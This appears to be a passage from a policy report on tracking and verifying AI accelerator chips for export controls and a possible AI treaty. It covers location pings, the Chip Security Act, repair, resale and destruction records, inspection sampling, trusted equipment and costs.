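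BIS could not do all this work itself. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar thinks even that would not be enough. Exporters could do some of the checks, or BIS could accredit independent auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

### Dividing the work

Avellar suggests using pings to look for problems first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This can greatly reduce the number of chips inspectors have to check. Suppose that 3,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site don't respond to pings for legitimate reasons, and that another 100 don't respond because smugglers have taken them. Inspectors who sample only from these 3,100 chips need about 90 checks for a 95% chance of picking a missing one. They would need 2,950 if they sampled from all 100,000.

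Checking only silent chips works if the stolen chips are silent. If the smugglers have extracted the keys, all 100 will seem to be answering from the right place, and inspectors will never find them. Inspectors therefore also need to check some chips that appear to be fine. Adding 300 of these would give them a good chance of noticing large-scale key theft, meaning theft that affects at least 1% of the chips that answer.

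Pings are of little use at a data center with no outside connection, such as a military one, so inspectors there would need to check the full sample. Pings also can't reveal undeclared chips whose keys are not in the register, because the landmarks only ping registered chips. Finding those extra chips still requires inspectors, cameras and intelligence agencies.

Somebody also has to act on a finding. McGuire reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it. A single body tracking every chip, as CSET proposes, would address this problem directly.

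### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced American chips sold abroad. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill covered chips in two export-control categories and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

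The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in the original and revised versions. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the text at length.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
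| Companies report failed checks or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Officials assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce Department requires stronger mechanisms | Must, if it finds them appropriate | May, within two years of the assessment |

If the March text became law in December 2026, basic checks might not start until December 2027, and stronger ones might not start until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, and the department could move faster.

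A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Pings and periodic on-site audits are both options. The Commerce Department would decide which to use, so even if the Act passes, chips might never have to answer pings. Rehman mainly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give an operator time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The department could fix this in its rules.

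The reporting requirement may be more important. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been illegally diverted, once they have had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. On a plain reading, this covers chips that don't respond, which the original requirement to report credible evidence of diversion might have missed.

The Act is much narrower than a treaty would need to be. It applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not create an inventory of chips in American data centers. It would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. This is a good argument, because chips are much harder to count after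 they have been sold.

The bill's best chance of becoming law in 2026 is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. In mid-2026, Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding chip security language to a House bill. Under the amendment, the assessment of possible mechanisms would begin on the day of enactment. In July, *Tech* (2026), a report on Senator Banks's website, said that a package of changes to the Senate defense bill would include the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

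The defense bill's final text was due in December. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Two days later, McGuire wrote that Congress was likely to pass three export-control measures, presumably the same three, by year's end. As of December 5, the Chip Security Act was still a proposal.

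BIS may not need to wait for it. McGuire notes that in November the administration began requiring licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Avellar proposes, among other things, that BIS require location checks as a condition of export, and a license is an obvious way to impose that condition.

### The dispute over the Act

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia had already objected in August 2025 to proposals for building tracking or disabling features into its hardware, calling such features "permanent flaws" and a gift to hackers, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. An early opinion piece, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI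 Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that the bill did not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

Nvidia's private position seems to have been different. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, used to work as a particle physicist and has designed computer chips. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on November 12, 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had acknowledged the company could meet the tracking requirements. *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, gives their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster added that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

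This is one side's memory of private conversations, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but other evidence makes it believable. Independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed with Foster that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays that it could indicate which country the chips were in, and that Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

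Fleet Intelligence is optional, so a smuggler would not use it. It is good evidence that Nvidia can build location checks, but much weaker evidence that the checks would work against an owner trying to defeat them. The industry can fairly call pings "untested" against determined smugglers, but "infeasible" is harder to defend, especially since the Act would also accept on-site audits.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also says audits would let data centers without an internet connection comply. In response to concerns about surveillance, the group says the location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages, because verifying a chip's location does not require a key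 to anyone's data.

The reply about surveillance fits the original bill better than the March version, which would require companies to report failed checks as well as evidence of diversion. Leaving the data with companies also means trusting them to comply. McGuire thinks the Megaspeed affair exposed a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and showed the risk of relying on private companies to enforce export controls. CSET's independent operator would better address worries about both surveillance and compliance, since neither the government nor the seller would run the servers.

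Foreign customers may still be suspicious. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and The Decoder reports that Nvidia's location software has added to suspicion in Beijing. However, experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security. Under American export controls, buyers have to accept the mechanism Washington chooses or buy other chips. A treaty would need a mechanism that both governments had examined, and China would have little reason to trust landmark servers run by a contractor certified by the US Commerce Department.

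## Repair, resale and destruction

Inspections and pings can reveal that a chip is missing only while the register lists it. The safest way to steal a chip is therefore to get it removed from the register for an ordinary reason, by reporting that it broke, was sold to another company or was scrapped.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and replaces 5% of them, or 5,000, each year. If nobody verifies what happens to a fifth of the old chips, the operator can divert up to 1,000 a year. After five years, that could be 5,000 chips, enough for one of the secret sites that worry Scher and Thiergart. If 1,000 chips on a list of 100,000 were missing, 300 random checks would probably reveal the loss. The same checks would not detect these diversions, because the old chips have been removed from the list and every chip still on it is in its rack.

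### From the rack to the repair depot

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. Monitoring software takes a machine offline when something looks wrong, and stress tests then run for many hours. If the machine fails them, a diagnostic system picks the part most likely to be faulty from over 100 replaceable parts. A technician reconnects or replaces that part, and the tests run again. Many faults clear after one reconnection. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a similar routine at a cluster of more than 10,000 chips, where only confirmed faults lead to a repair or a return to the vendor.

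"Failed" can therefore mean a loose connection or a chip that will never work again. For the account, what matters is whether the module leaves the server. No agreement has rules for this, but a procedure could go as follows:

1. The technician records the identity of the module coming out and the one going in, on the day of the swap.
2. The failed module goes into a sealed cabinet and then, in a sealed crate, to the repair depot. It stays on the operator's list, marked "in repair".
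3. The depot reads the module's identity on arrival and tests it.
4. If the repair works, the module returns under the same identity. If the depot has to move the packaged chip to a new board, a witness attaches a new tag, because lifting the chip breaks the old one.
5. If the vendor sends a different chip instead, the old one moves to the vendor's list and stays there until someone repairs or destroys it.

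The last step is easy to neglect, because an operator with a working replacement has little reason to care about the old chip. Repairs can also take a long time. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on running a training cluster with new hardware, reports that repair times depended mainly on when outside companies could service the accelerators. If repairs in the example take three months, about 1,250 chips are away at any moment, but an operator that says they take six can explain the absence of 2,500. Each repair therefore needs a deadline, as each shipment does. Repair depots also need to be declared sites, but Baker's list of permitted places for chips does not mention them.

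### Why failure rates reveal little

Published failure rates measure different things, which makes it hard for an inspector to catch false reports by comparing an operator's failure rate with a normal one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists what interrupted a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 newer chips, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites figures from IBM. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand chips.

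| Source | What it counts | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from faults in the chip or its memory | 3.3% per chip |
| Lablup | All failure events, including slow machines | 22 per 100 chips |
| *ReviveMoE*, citing IBM | Hardware failures, many needing vendor repair | 24% to 60% |
| Cao and colleagues | Accelerators replaced | 0.8% |

The yearly rates are simple extrapolations. The first assumes eight chips per server and uses Meta's average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, of which the chip or its memory caused about 32%. Lablup recorded only 17 events in 55 days, and it lists resets, reboots and restarts, but not replacements, as remedies for chip errors.

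Only the last row counts replacements, and it is based on a single failed accelerator. Cao and colleagues report a device failure rate of 6.25%, but seven of their eight failed devices were ordinary processors or network cards. They had also stress-tested the chips beforehand and removed the weak ones. The 5% in the example is therefore an assumption, and an inspector would have trouble disputing it. An operator that actually replaced 4% could report 5% and have 1,000 working chips to spare each year.

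The kind of fault doesn't help much either, because the parts that fail most often differ between systems. Cui (2025) found in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip on one large system. At Meta, however, memory was the leading cause of interruptions.

New sites may be the hardest to judge. TBPN Digest (2026), summarizing remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives a return rate of 10–15% in the first two weeks for Nvidia's Hopper chips and a higher rate for the newer Blackwell chips. The figure is secondhand and weaker evidence than the others. If it is roughly right, a new site with 100,000 chips would return more than 10,000 of them while inspectors were trying to make their first count.

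Finding working chips in the "failed" pile would not prove cheating, since some faults are intermittent. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes an operator that keeps previously faulty machines out of large training runs because they tend to fail again even after repair. Honest operators also need spare chips. Cui projects that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures, or 5,000 to 20,000 chips in the example.

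The best approach is probably to keep a chip on the list after its operator reports that it has failed. The chip would still have a declared location, and inspectors could ask to see it like any other. The operator would then gain nothing from a false report before trying to sell or scrap the chip.

### Changing hands

Old accelerators are cheap and still useful. Cao and colleagues found that Nvidia's V100, which launched at $10,000 in 2018, sold for $60 in March 2026, while the A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900. They built their 128-chip cluster entirely from used parts and ran a language model with 70 billion parameters on it. The cluster produced about 1,500 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 37,000 for eight of Nvidia's much newer B200s.

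Measured by peak speed, those 128 chips are equivalent to slightly more than 16 H100s, which puts the cluster just over the limit at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would require registration. A copy would cost about $22,000, so price is a poor guide to when an old chip should stop being counted. Tracking must also be inexpensive, since 2% of a V100's price is $1.20. An agreement would need to specify when to stop counting all chips of a given model, based on what many of them could do together.

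When a chip is sold, its owner, location and holder (whoever must produce it for an inspector) might not all change together. A lender can take title to chips that never leave their racks, a depot can hold chips it does not own, and a cloud company can be responsible for chips in a rented building. The register should therefore record the owner, location and holder separately.

A workable rule would keep the seller responsible until the chip has demonstrably arrived:

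1. The seller gives notice of the sale, listing each chip, the buyer and the destination.
2. The register marks the chips "in transfer", with a deadline, and they travel under seal.
3. The buyer accepts responsibility, and someone outside the sale confirms the identities at the new address.
4. The register changes the holder and releases the seller.

If the buyer is a shell company that disappears before the third step, the seller still has to account for the chips. Sellers would dislike this, but it would give them a strong reason to check their customers.

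Each chip also needs exactly one entry, which follows it through every sale. If each country kept a separate register, the seller's country could close its entry as "exported" while the buyer's country never opened one, and neither register would list the chip. If both countries kept an entry open, someone could use the spare one to pass off an undeclared chip as a declared one. An entry for each server would not be enough, because dealers break servers up.

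Brokers can always claim that the chip an inspector wants to see was shipped the day before. Baker suggests requiring data centers and storage sites to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. The same rule could apply to resellers. If the minimum were ten days, an inspector who arrived within ten days of a delivery would know that the chips should still be there.

### What comes out of a scrapped server

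Inspectors who cannot watch a warhead being dismantled have to account for what leaves the room. *Confirmation of Nuclear Treaty Limited Items* (MacArthur, Hauck and Smith, 2013) defines dismantlement as separating the nuclear material from the explosive. Inspectors would confirm that the declared container holds nuclear material and no explosive, and that no nuclear material is anywhere else. They could track the explosive instead, but it is harder to detect.

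A scrapped server can also be taken apart for useful pieces, and the packaged chips are the ones to follow most closely. If a server with eight accelerators goes into the scrapping room, each of the eight packaged chips must either be shredded or come out with its identity still on the list. Otherwise, a recycler could certify that it destroyed "one server" after destroying only the case, fans and power supplies and sending all eight chips to a dealer. The boards also matter, because an accelerator is hard to use without a compatible one. But used boards are on sale, so destroying them would only slow a cheater down.

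In Baker's "elimination inspections", inspectors would watch a specified destruction procedure, with unattended surveillance equipment as a second check. The inspections would also cover chip-making machines. Baker's alternative is to require a period of storage so that chips are unusable or obsolete before elimination.

### How long until a chip is obsolete?

Storing chips until they are obsolete avoids the need to prove destruction immediately, but the wait could be long. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that an H100 earned $36,000 in profit in its second year and lost over $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. That suggests an economic life of about three years. Goedecke, a blogger who reviewed the evidence, points to longer lifespans. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, and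 Google says that some of its own chips are still fully in use after eight years. New software can also make an old chip faster, as Fortune (2025) notes of the A100, so chips can stay useful past the obsolescence date set in an agreement.

A government running a secret site would not need to make a profit, so the three-year figure is a poor guide for a treaty. If the operator in the example had to store chips for eight years, its warehouse would eventually hold 40,000 chips, enough for eight secret sites. Sealing and sampling a warehouse is much easier than monitoring a busy data center, but a government that abandoned the agreement could take all the chips at once. Storage seems most useful for a few months, before an inspection or while a dispute about the chips' identity is being settled.

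### Proving that the right chip was destroyed

An inspector who watches a chip being shredded still has to know which chip it is. If the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case had been sent to a scrapyard instead of audited, shredding them would also have destroyed the evidence of the swap.

| What the operator might present | What should reveal it |
|---|---|
| A dummy module | It cannot do a real chip's calculations |
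| A cheaper working chip | Its signature and speed do not match the record |
| A dead chip under a working chip's number | Its physical tag does not match the record |
| A genuine tagged board with the processor removed | It fails the function test; an X-ray shows the gap |

The third case is the most difficult. A dead chip cannot sign anything, so the electronic check is unavailable when an operator wants to pass off a dead chip as a working one. The inspector then has to rely on the physical tag, so a tag is worth fitting even if pings work well. If the tag is damaged too, the inspector could send the chip to a laboratory or leave the entry open and count it against the operator. An allowance of 1% would permit 50 such chips a year in the example.

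MacArthur and colleagues compare the points at which inspectors could confirm that an item is a warhead. They favor checking when it enters the monitoring system, again just before dismantlement and again afterward, with the option of random checks in between. The check afterward can be easier for a warhead, because the explosive no longer shields the nuclear material. For a chip it is nearly useless, since fragments of silicon have no working key and usually no intact tag. The check just before destruction therefore has to carry most of the weight, in this order:

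1. **Confirm identity.** The inspector compares the tag with the register and, if the chip works, asks it for a signature.
2. **Confirm function.** The chip runs a test with a known answer, and the inspector checks its speed, memory and power use. If the operator says it is dead, the inspector compares the fault with the repair log and X-rays the package.
3. **Destroy.** The chip goes straight into the shredder without leaving the inspector's sight. Inspectors search the machine before and after each batch for a compartment where a chip could drop out whole.
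4. **Retire the record.** The register marks the identity as destroyed, with the date and the witnesses.

The inspector confirms the chip's identity first to know what performance to expect. The function test also checks earlier failure reports, and an operator must explain why chips it reported as failed keep working. The chip's retirement must be recorded last, after its destruction, because nobody would look for a chip that was diverted after the register listed it as retired.

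At fifteen minutes per chip, the checks in the example would take 1,250 hours a year, which one inspector could manage. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million chips worldwide, which would require about 130 inspectors at the same replacement rate. Testing only a sample of the chips for function would save time. If a fifth of the 5,000 chips were dummies, 14 random tests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only 1% were dummies, it would take about 290 tests to have the same chance. Inspectors should still confirm every chip's identity, and choose the sample only after the operator has handed over the whole batch.

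Gerdes and colleagues offer two ideas from warhead monitoring that would fit here. One is to let inspectors keep used monitoring equipment, such as the seals from scrap crates, and examine it for tampering. The other is to make the host demonstrate compliance, so that its staff succeed by convincing the inspectors rather than fooling them. Under that rule, a chip would stay on the operator's account until the operator proved the chip had been destroyed, just as a host must surrender a buddy tag when it gives up a warhead.

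The register should never delete or reissue a retired identity. The landmark servers could keep the retired chip's public key and still accept its replies. A reply would mean that the chip had survived or that someone had stolen its key, and either would justify inspecting the operator that reported the chip destroyed.

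## Whether the whole chain would hold

If a chip listed in the register as destroyed answers a ping, someone may have saved it from the shredder, or a clerk may have retired the wrong record. Inspectors would often face this kind of doubt. If a million chips each went through six handovers, and staff made only one recording error in every 10,000 handovers, there would be about 600 discrepancies even if nobody had stolen anything.

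### Sorting mistakes from diversion

Most of the 600 should be easy to clear up. A mistyped number often shows up as a missing chip in one place and an unexpected one in another, and software can match the two. If no match turns up, the holder has to produce the chip by a deadline so that an inspector can read its tag. Holders can usually do this unless they have sold the chip.

Inspectors would then look at how the remaining cases are spread. Honest mistakes should occur roughly in proportion to handovers, so a warehouse with 1% of the handovers should have about six cases. By chance alone, it would have 15 or more only about one time in 700. A broken scanner could also cause a cluster, so a cluster justifies a visit but not an accusation. Cases that share a buyer or a freight company deserve more suspicion than cases that share a clerk.

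The total number of discrepancies is much less useful. If smugglers took 100 chips, the total would rise from 600 to 700, which would stand out only if inspectors knew the normal error rate precisely. If that rate could be 20% higher or lower, there could be anywhere from 480 to 720 discrepancies without any smuggling. Inspectors therefore have to resolve each discrepancy individually. The 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate exist would produce about 12,000 discrepancies, which would take six people a year to resolve at an hour each.

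Some cases will stay unclear. For these, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests responding in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site or company more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases they could demand that the host switch off some of its computers. Partial penalties would discourage a host from building up a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

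Baker and colleagues also propose a duty to report violations. A cloud company or host government should usually notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one suggests that it was involved. This duty would suit chip custody well, because inspectors would have more reason to suspect a company that waits for an audit to find 40 missing chips than one that reports them within a week.

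### How many missing chips matter

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's core purpose as detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time. The agency does not try to account for every gram. No one has agreed on what a significant quantity of chips would be, and the candidate thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000.

| Basis for the threshold | Chips | Honest record errors worldwide for each chip in the threshold |
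|---|---|---|
| A banned training run lasting four months, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 100 | 120 |
| A secret site of the size that worries Scher and Thiergart | 5,000 | 2.4 |
| Baker's lower figure for a serious violation | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| Baker's upper figure | 100,000 | 0.12 |

The last column divides the 12,000 errors by the threshold. With a threshold of 100,000 chips, inspectors could leave every error unresolved and still notice a significant loss. With a threshold of 100, they would have to resolve more than 99% of the errors to leave fewer than the number of missing chips they were looking for.

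A threshold for missing chips has to include how long they could run as well as how many there are, because fewer chips can do the same work if they run for longer. The draft treaty's two examples, 1,000 H100s for 12 days and 100 for four months, both come to roughly 12,000 chip-days. Baker's lower figure is based on 10,000 chips running for a year, or 3.65 million chip-days, about 300 times as many. Inspectors could also use a threshold in chip-days to work out how quickly they had to find the loss.

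The threshold would have to fall over time because, as Baker and colleagues point out, better chips and more efficient algorithms keep making violations easier. They doubt that any agreement could prevent a fixed level of AI capability indefinitely. For export controls, a threshold of several thousand chips seems reasonable for now, since the aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings. A ban like the draft treaty's would need a threshold of about a hundred chips, which record-keeping alone probably can't support.

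### Equipment that both sides have to trust

An inspector's conclusions also depend on tag readers, cameras and electronic seals, and either side might have rigged them. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz uses "certification" for the host's check that a device is safe and leaks nothing, and "authentication" for the inspector's check that its readings are accurate.

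Both sides would like to be the last to hold the device. If the inspector has it last, the host may worry about a hidden transmitter, and if the host has it last, the inspector may worry about a false green light. MacArthur and colleagues propose a way around this, similar to the "choose or keep" rule for seals but starting with joint design:

1. The two sides design the device together, and each keeps a copy of the design.
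2. The host examines several finished devices and certifies all of them.
3. The inspector picks one at random to use and one or more to take home. Any others go into storage under both sides' seals.
4. The inspector's laboratory takes the home copies apart and compares them with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen device at the host's site, and the inspection begins.

Suppose the host could secretly rig some of ten tag readers, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and another to examine. The host's best plan is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged reader and examines a good one. If the inspector examines three, the host's best chance falls to 13%. These figures assume that the laboratory always recognizes a rigged reader and that nobody alters the chosen reader after the selection, so the readers need a chain of custody of their own. MacArthur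 and colleagues warn that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive.

Complicated devices are harder to check. Brotz recommends comparing each stage of the design with the one before it to look for missing or extra functions. Once both sides trust a piece of software, they can compare later copies with it bit by bit. But it is much harder to show that a circuit does only what its written requirements describe, and many of the tools for this did not exist when Brotz wrote.

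A particle-tag reader is a fairly good candidate for joint development because it is little more than a camera, some lights and software. In 2007, according to the UK government, Britain and Norway began jointly designing a simple instrument to identify radioactive sources without revealing secret details. The buddy tag needs more work, since DeLand and colleagues left certification and authentication out of their project.

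### When the chip is part of the equipment

An accelerator that signs a statement about its own identity is also inspection equipment. Brotz treats equipment as the host's if the host was the last to have sole control of it, even if it was bought from an ordinary shop. By that rule, a chip that has spent two years in an operator's rack is the host's equipment, regardless of who designed it.

If the host's side also designed and made the chip, the manufacturer could have kept copies of the keys or overstated the chip's performance. Baker and colleagues suggest canceling keys that the manufacturer might control. They also suggest taking a random sample of chips, removing their layers one at a time, scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the declared design. Advanced chips can have up to 100 layers, so this would be slow unless laboratories worked on many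 copies at once. The designer would also have to hand over some of its most valuable secrets.

If the inspector's side designed the chip, the host would have more reason to worry. It may suspect that the chip contains a hidden way to spy on its work or shut down its computers. The inspector would have more confidence in the design, but would still have to check whether the operator had tampered with the chip.

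Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip have much more potential for checks that both governments could accept, because designers would not have to reveal how their best chips work. A physical tag fits this approach well because a jointly built camera can read it without either side having to trust the chip, provided both sides watch the tag being attached at the packaging plant.

Outsiders could also help find weaknesses. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds a serious flaw. Baker and colleagues would keep some details secret, since a published design also helps cheaters. It seems a sensible compromise to publish the design of a tag reader but keep the choice of chips secret until the inspection.

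### Trials on accelerators

The published tests of warhead tags, seals and buddy tags discussed in earlier sections used weapons, dummies, containers and samples of material rather than working accelerators. In the closest case, Merkle and colleagues tested how well particle-tag resin sticks to circuit boards and microchips.

Researchers have tried some purely electronic methods on real chips, including Tee and Happel's hardware fingerprints. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran confidential AI safety tests using security features built into chips. The tests examined what a model could do rather than where the chips were. Baker and colleagues also list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still needs suitable designs and manufacturers.

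A useful trial would have to include people trying to cheat, which the exercises with mock warheads did not. To support Baker's estimate of at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, the inspectors would have to catch 29 out of 29 cheating attempts. That number is manageable for a trial in one data center, though a government would probably think of attacks that the testers had not.

### What the records give away

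Custody records contain less than a company's software or data, but they are still worth stealing. A competitor could learn when a company was expanding and how often its equipment failed. A foreign government could find out which sites held most of a country's computing power. Thieves could learn when crates worth about $280,000 each were due to be moved.

Baker and colleagues consider records of who owns chips less sensitive than records of how the chips are used, which would include AI models and algorithms. They acknowledge that a list of data centers could help an enemy choose military targets. A monthly list would be less dangerous than a live map, and an inspector rarely needs to know a truck's current location as long as the chips arrive before their deadline.

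In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is more worried, arguing that each extra measure of assurance may expose something valuable. Daley also argues that better AI analysis will help inspectors both detect violations and infer things the host never agreed to reveal. For example, shipping dates and repair logs might each seem harmless, but together they could show which supplier's chips a military had stopped trusting.

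Hashed lists reduce this problem but make it harder to resolve mistakes. Inspectors can match a missing chip with an unexpected one only if the host reveals both entries. If each of the 600 discrepancies in the example involved two entries, settling them all would reveal at most about 1,200. Revealing that many entries from a list of a million chips would do little harm unless the errors involved secret sites.

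Who should hold the records depends on what they are for. For export controls, an independent operator of the kind CSET recommends could hold them and report only failed checks to the US government. For a treaty, Daley imagines a secretariat that both governments control and that receives only narrowly defined reports. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to trust a third party more than a rival, but a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence sources.

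A treaty would probably do best to leave the full records with the host and give the secretariat the hashed list. The secretariat would read the entries for sites it inspected and for discrepancies it was investigating. Chip sellers should not hold the register, since it would show them their competitors' sales.

### What it would cost

In 2023, Baker compared estimates for chip inspections with the IAEA's inspections, which numbered about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide and assumed that only some of them held cutting-edge AI chips. The IAEA's work has since grown a little, to more than 3,000 inspections and similar activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

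The number of sites with AI chips today is uncertain, but we can estimate it roughly from the number of chips. If the 20.2 million chips were in sites averaging 100,000 each, there would be about 200 sites. If the average were 10,000, there would be about 2,000, and an agency the size of the IAEA's inspectorate could still visit each one once a year. If an agreement had to cover sites with 100 chips, there could be as many as 200,000 sites, and the agency could visit only a small fraction of them.

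Baker also compared how many items inspectors would examine. The IAEA checked 25,000 seals a year and, by Baker's estimate, about 140,000 other items. Assuming a future world with 2.5 billion chips, Baker calculated that inspectors would need 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. The table applies the same formula to 20.2 million chips, counting each as one H100.

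| Loss that inspectors must detect | Checks a year | Compared with the IAEA's 165,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips within a year | About 460 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 chips within a year | About 4,700 | 3% |
| 1,000 chips within 12 days | About 1.4 million | 9 times as many |

The last row requires about 46,500 checks every 12 days, or 1.4 million a year. At two minutes each, these would occupy 24 people, not counting travel or the time needed to open servers. The burden on operators could be larger. If each check put a server with eight chips out of use for a day, the world would lose about 0.15% of its AI computing time. Under Baker's more cautious assumption of 100 chips per check, the loss would be nearly 2%.

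These figures cover only checks of declared chips. Baker calls the original calculations extremely rough and warns that costs could be much higher if inspectors had to interrupt chip factories. CSET's simulation, which favored pings over visits, also covered only the cost of checking locations.

Fetter and Garwin's allowance of a few percent of an item's price gives another limit. At 2%, or about $600 per H100, the budget for 20.2 million chips would be around $12 billion. If each chip makes three trips in sealed eight-chip cases, at $150 per case per trip, the cases would cost $56 per chip. With an inspector at $100 an hour, 15 minutes of checks at destruction would add $25 per chip, and 15 minutes of seal checks per case on each trip would add $9. That leaves about $500 per chip for the tag, the register, cameras and inspections, which should be enough for new chips if the tag is cheap.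 Developing the equipment and searching for secret sites would cost extra.

### What custody cannot show

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that:

- the host has described its declared computing accurately
- that computing follows the rules
- the host has not used its declared chips for anything else
- the host has no undeclared clusters of chips.

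A chain of custody lets inspectors track chips, but it does not show what the chips do. Tracking is enough to verify a limit on how many chips a country may own. For a rule about training or using AI models, inspectors can use it only to identify which chips they need to watch.

Even when the goal is to find undeclared clusters, chain of custody misses chips made in secret factories and chips that their owners never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten thought about a million existing chips might stay untraced. That would be 100 times Baker's lower figure for a serious violation, not counting any working chips that a factory passed off as rejects.

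A cheater will choose the route with the least risk. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching someone who takes chips from a declared data center but only a 30% chance of finding a secret one, the cheater's chance of being caught is 30%. Once custody is fairly good, extra money should go to finding hidden sites. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These could start sooner than most technical methods, but their success would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal they were.

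Inspectors need other equipment to find out what a declared chip computes, such as secure logs in the chip, devices that sample the data moving between servers, or power meters. Harack and colleagues caution that inspectors could see all the data entering and leaving a data center and still not know what it meant.

The draft treaty requires the host to switch off chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance that the chips are not doing banned work. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. Custody is most useful here, because inspectors can seal an idle server and leave it alone. But the owner would lose the use of very expensive equipment.

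### How much certainty is enough

Governments had a similar argument about nuclear tests. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not technical calculations. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

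Baker and colleagues try to reduce the doubt by combining six largely independent methods, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone. If each had only an even chance of catching a violation, all six together would have a 98% chance. That figure holds only if no single trick can defeat several methods. Baker and colleagues also say that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested. They consider only computing that uses thousands of chips for months, which makes high confidence easier to reach.

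Harack and colleagues consider a harder case, in which many small data centers can train a large model together and even military uses of AI may need checking. They still think that with a serious effort, countries could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years. But they leave it to negotiators to decide how much certainty is needed, and note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. If a foolproof system covered only 80% of a country's hardware, they say, how much the gap mattered would depend on why the countries made the agreement.

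Daley doubts that better technology will end the argument. Limits on what inspectors see leave some uncertainty, and domestic opponents can use it to demand more inspections, which would expose more secrets. Daley considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and allow monitoring of them, with no limit on AI capabilities. Missing one run would then be less serious. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to join.

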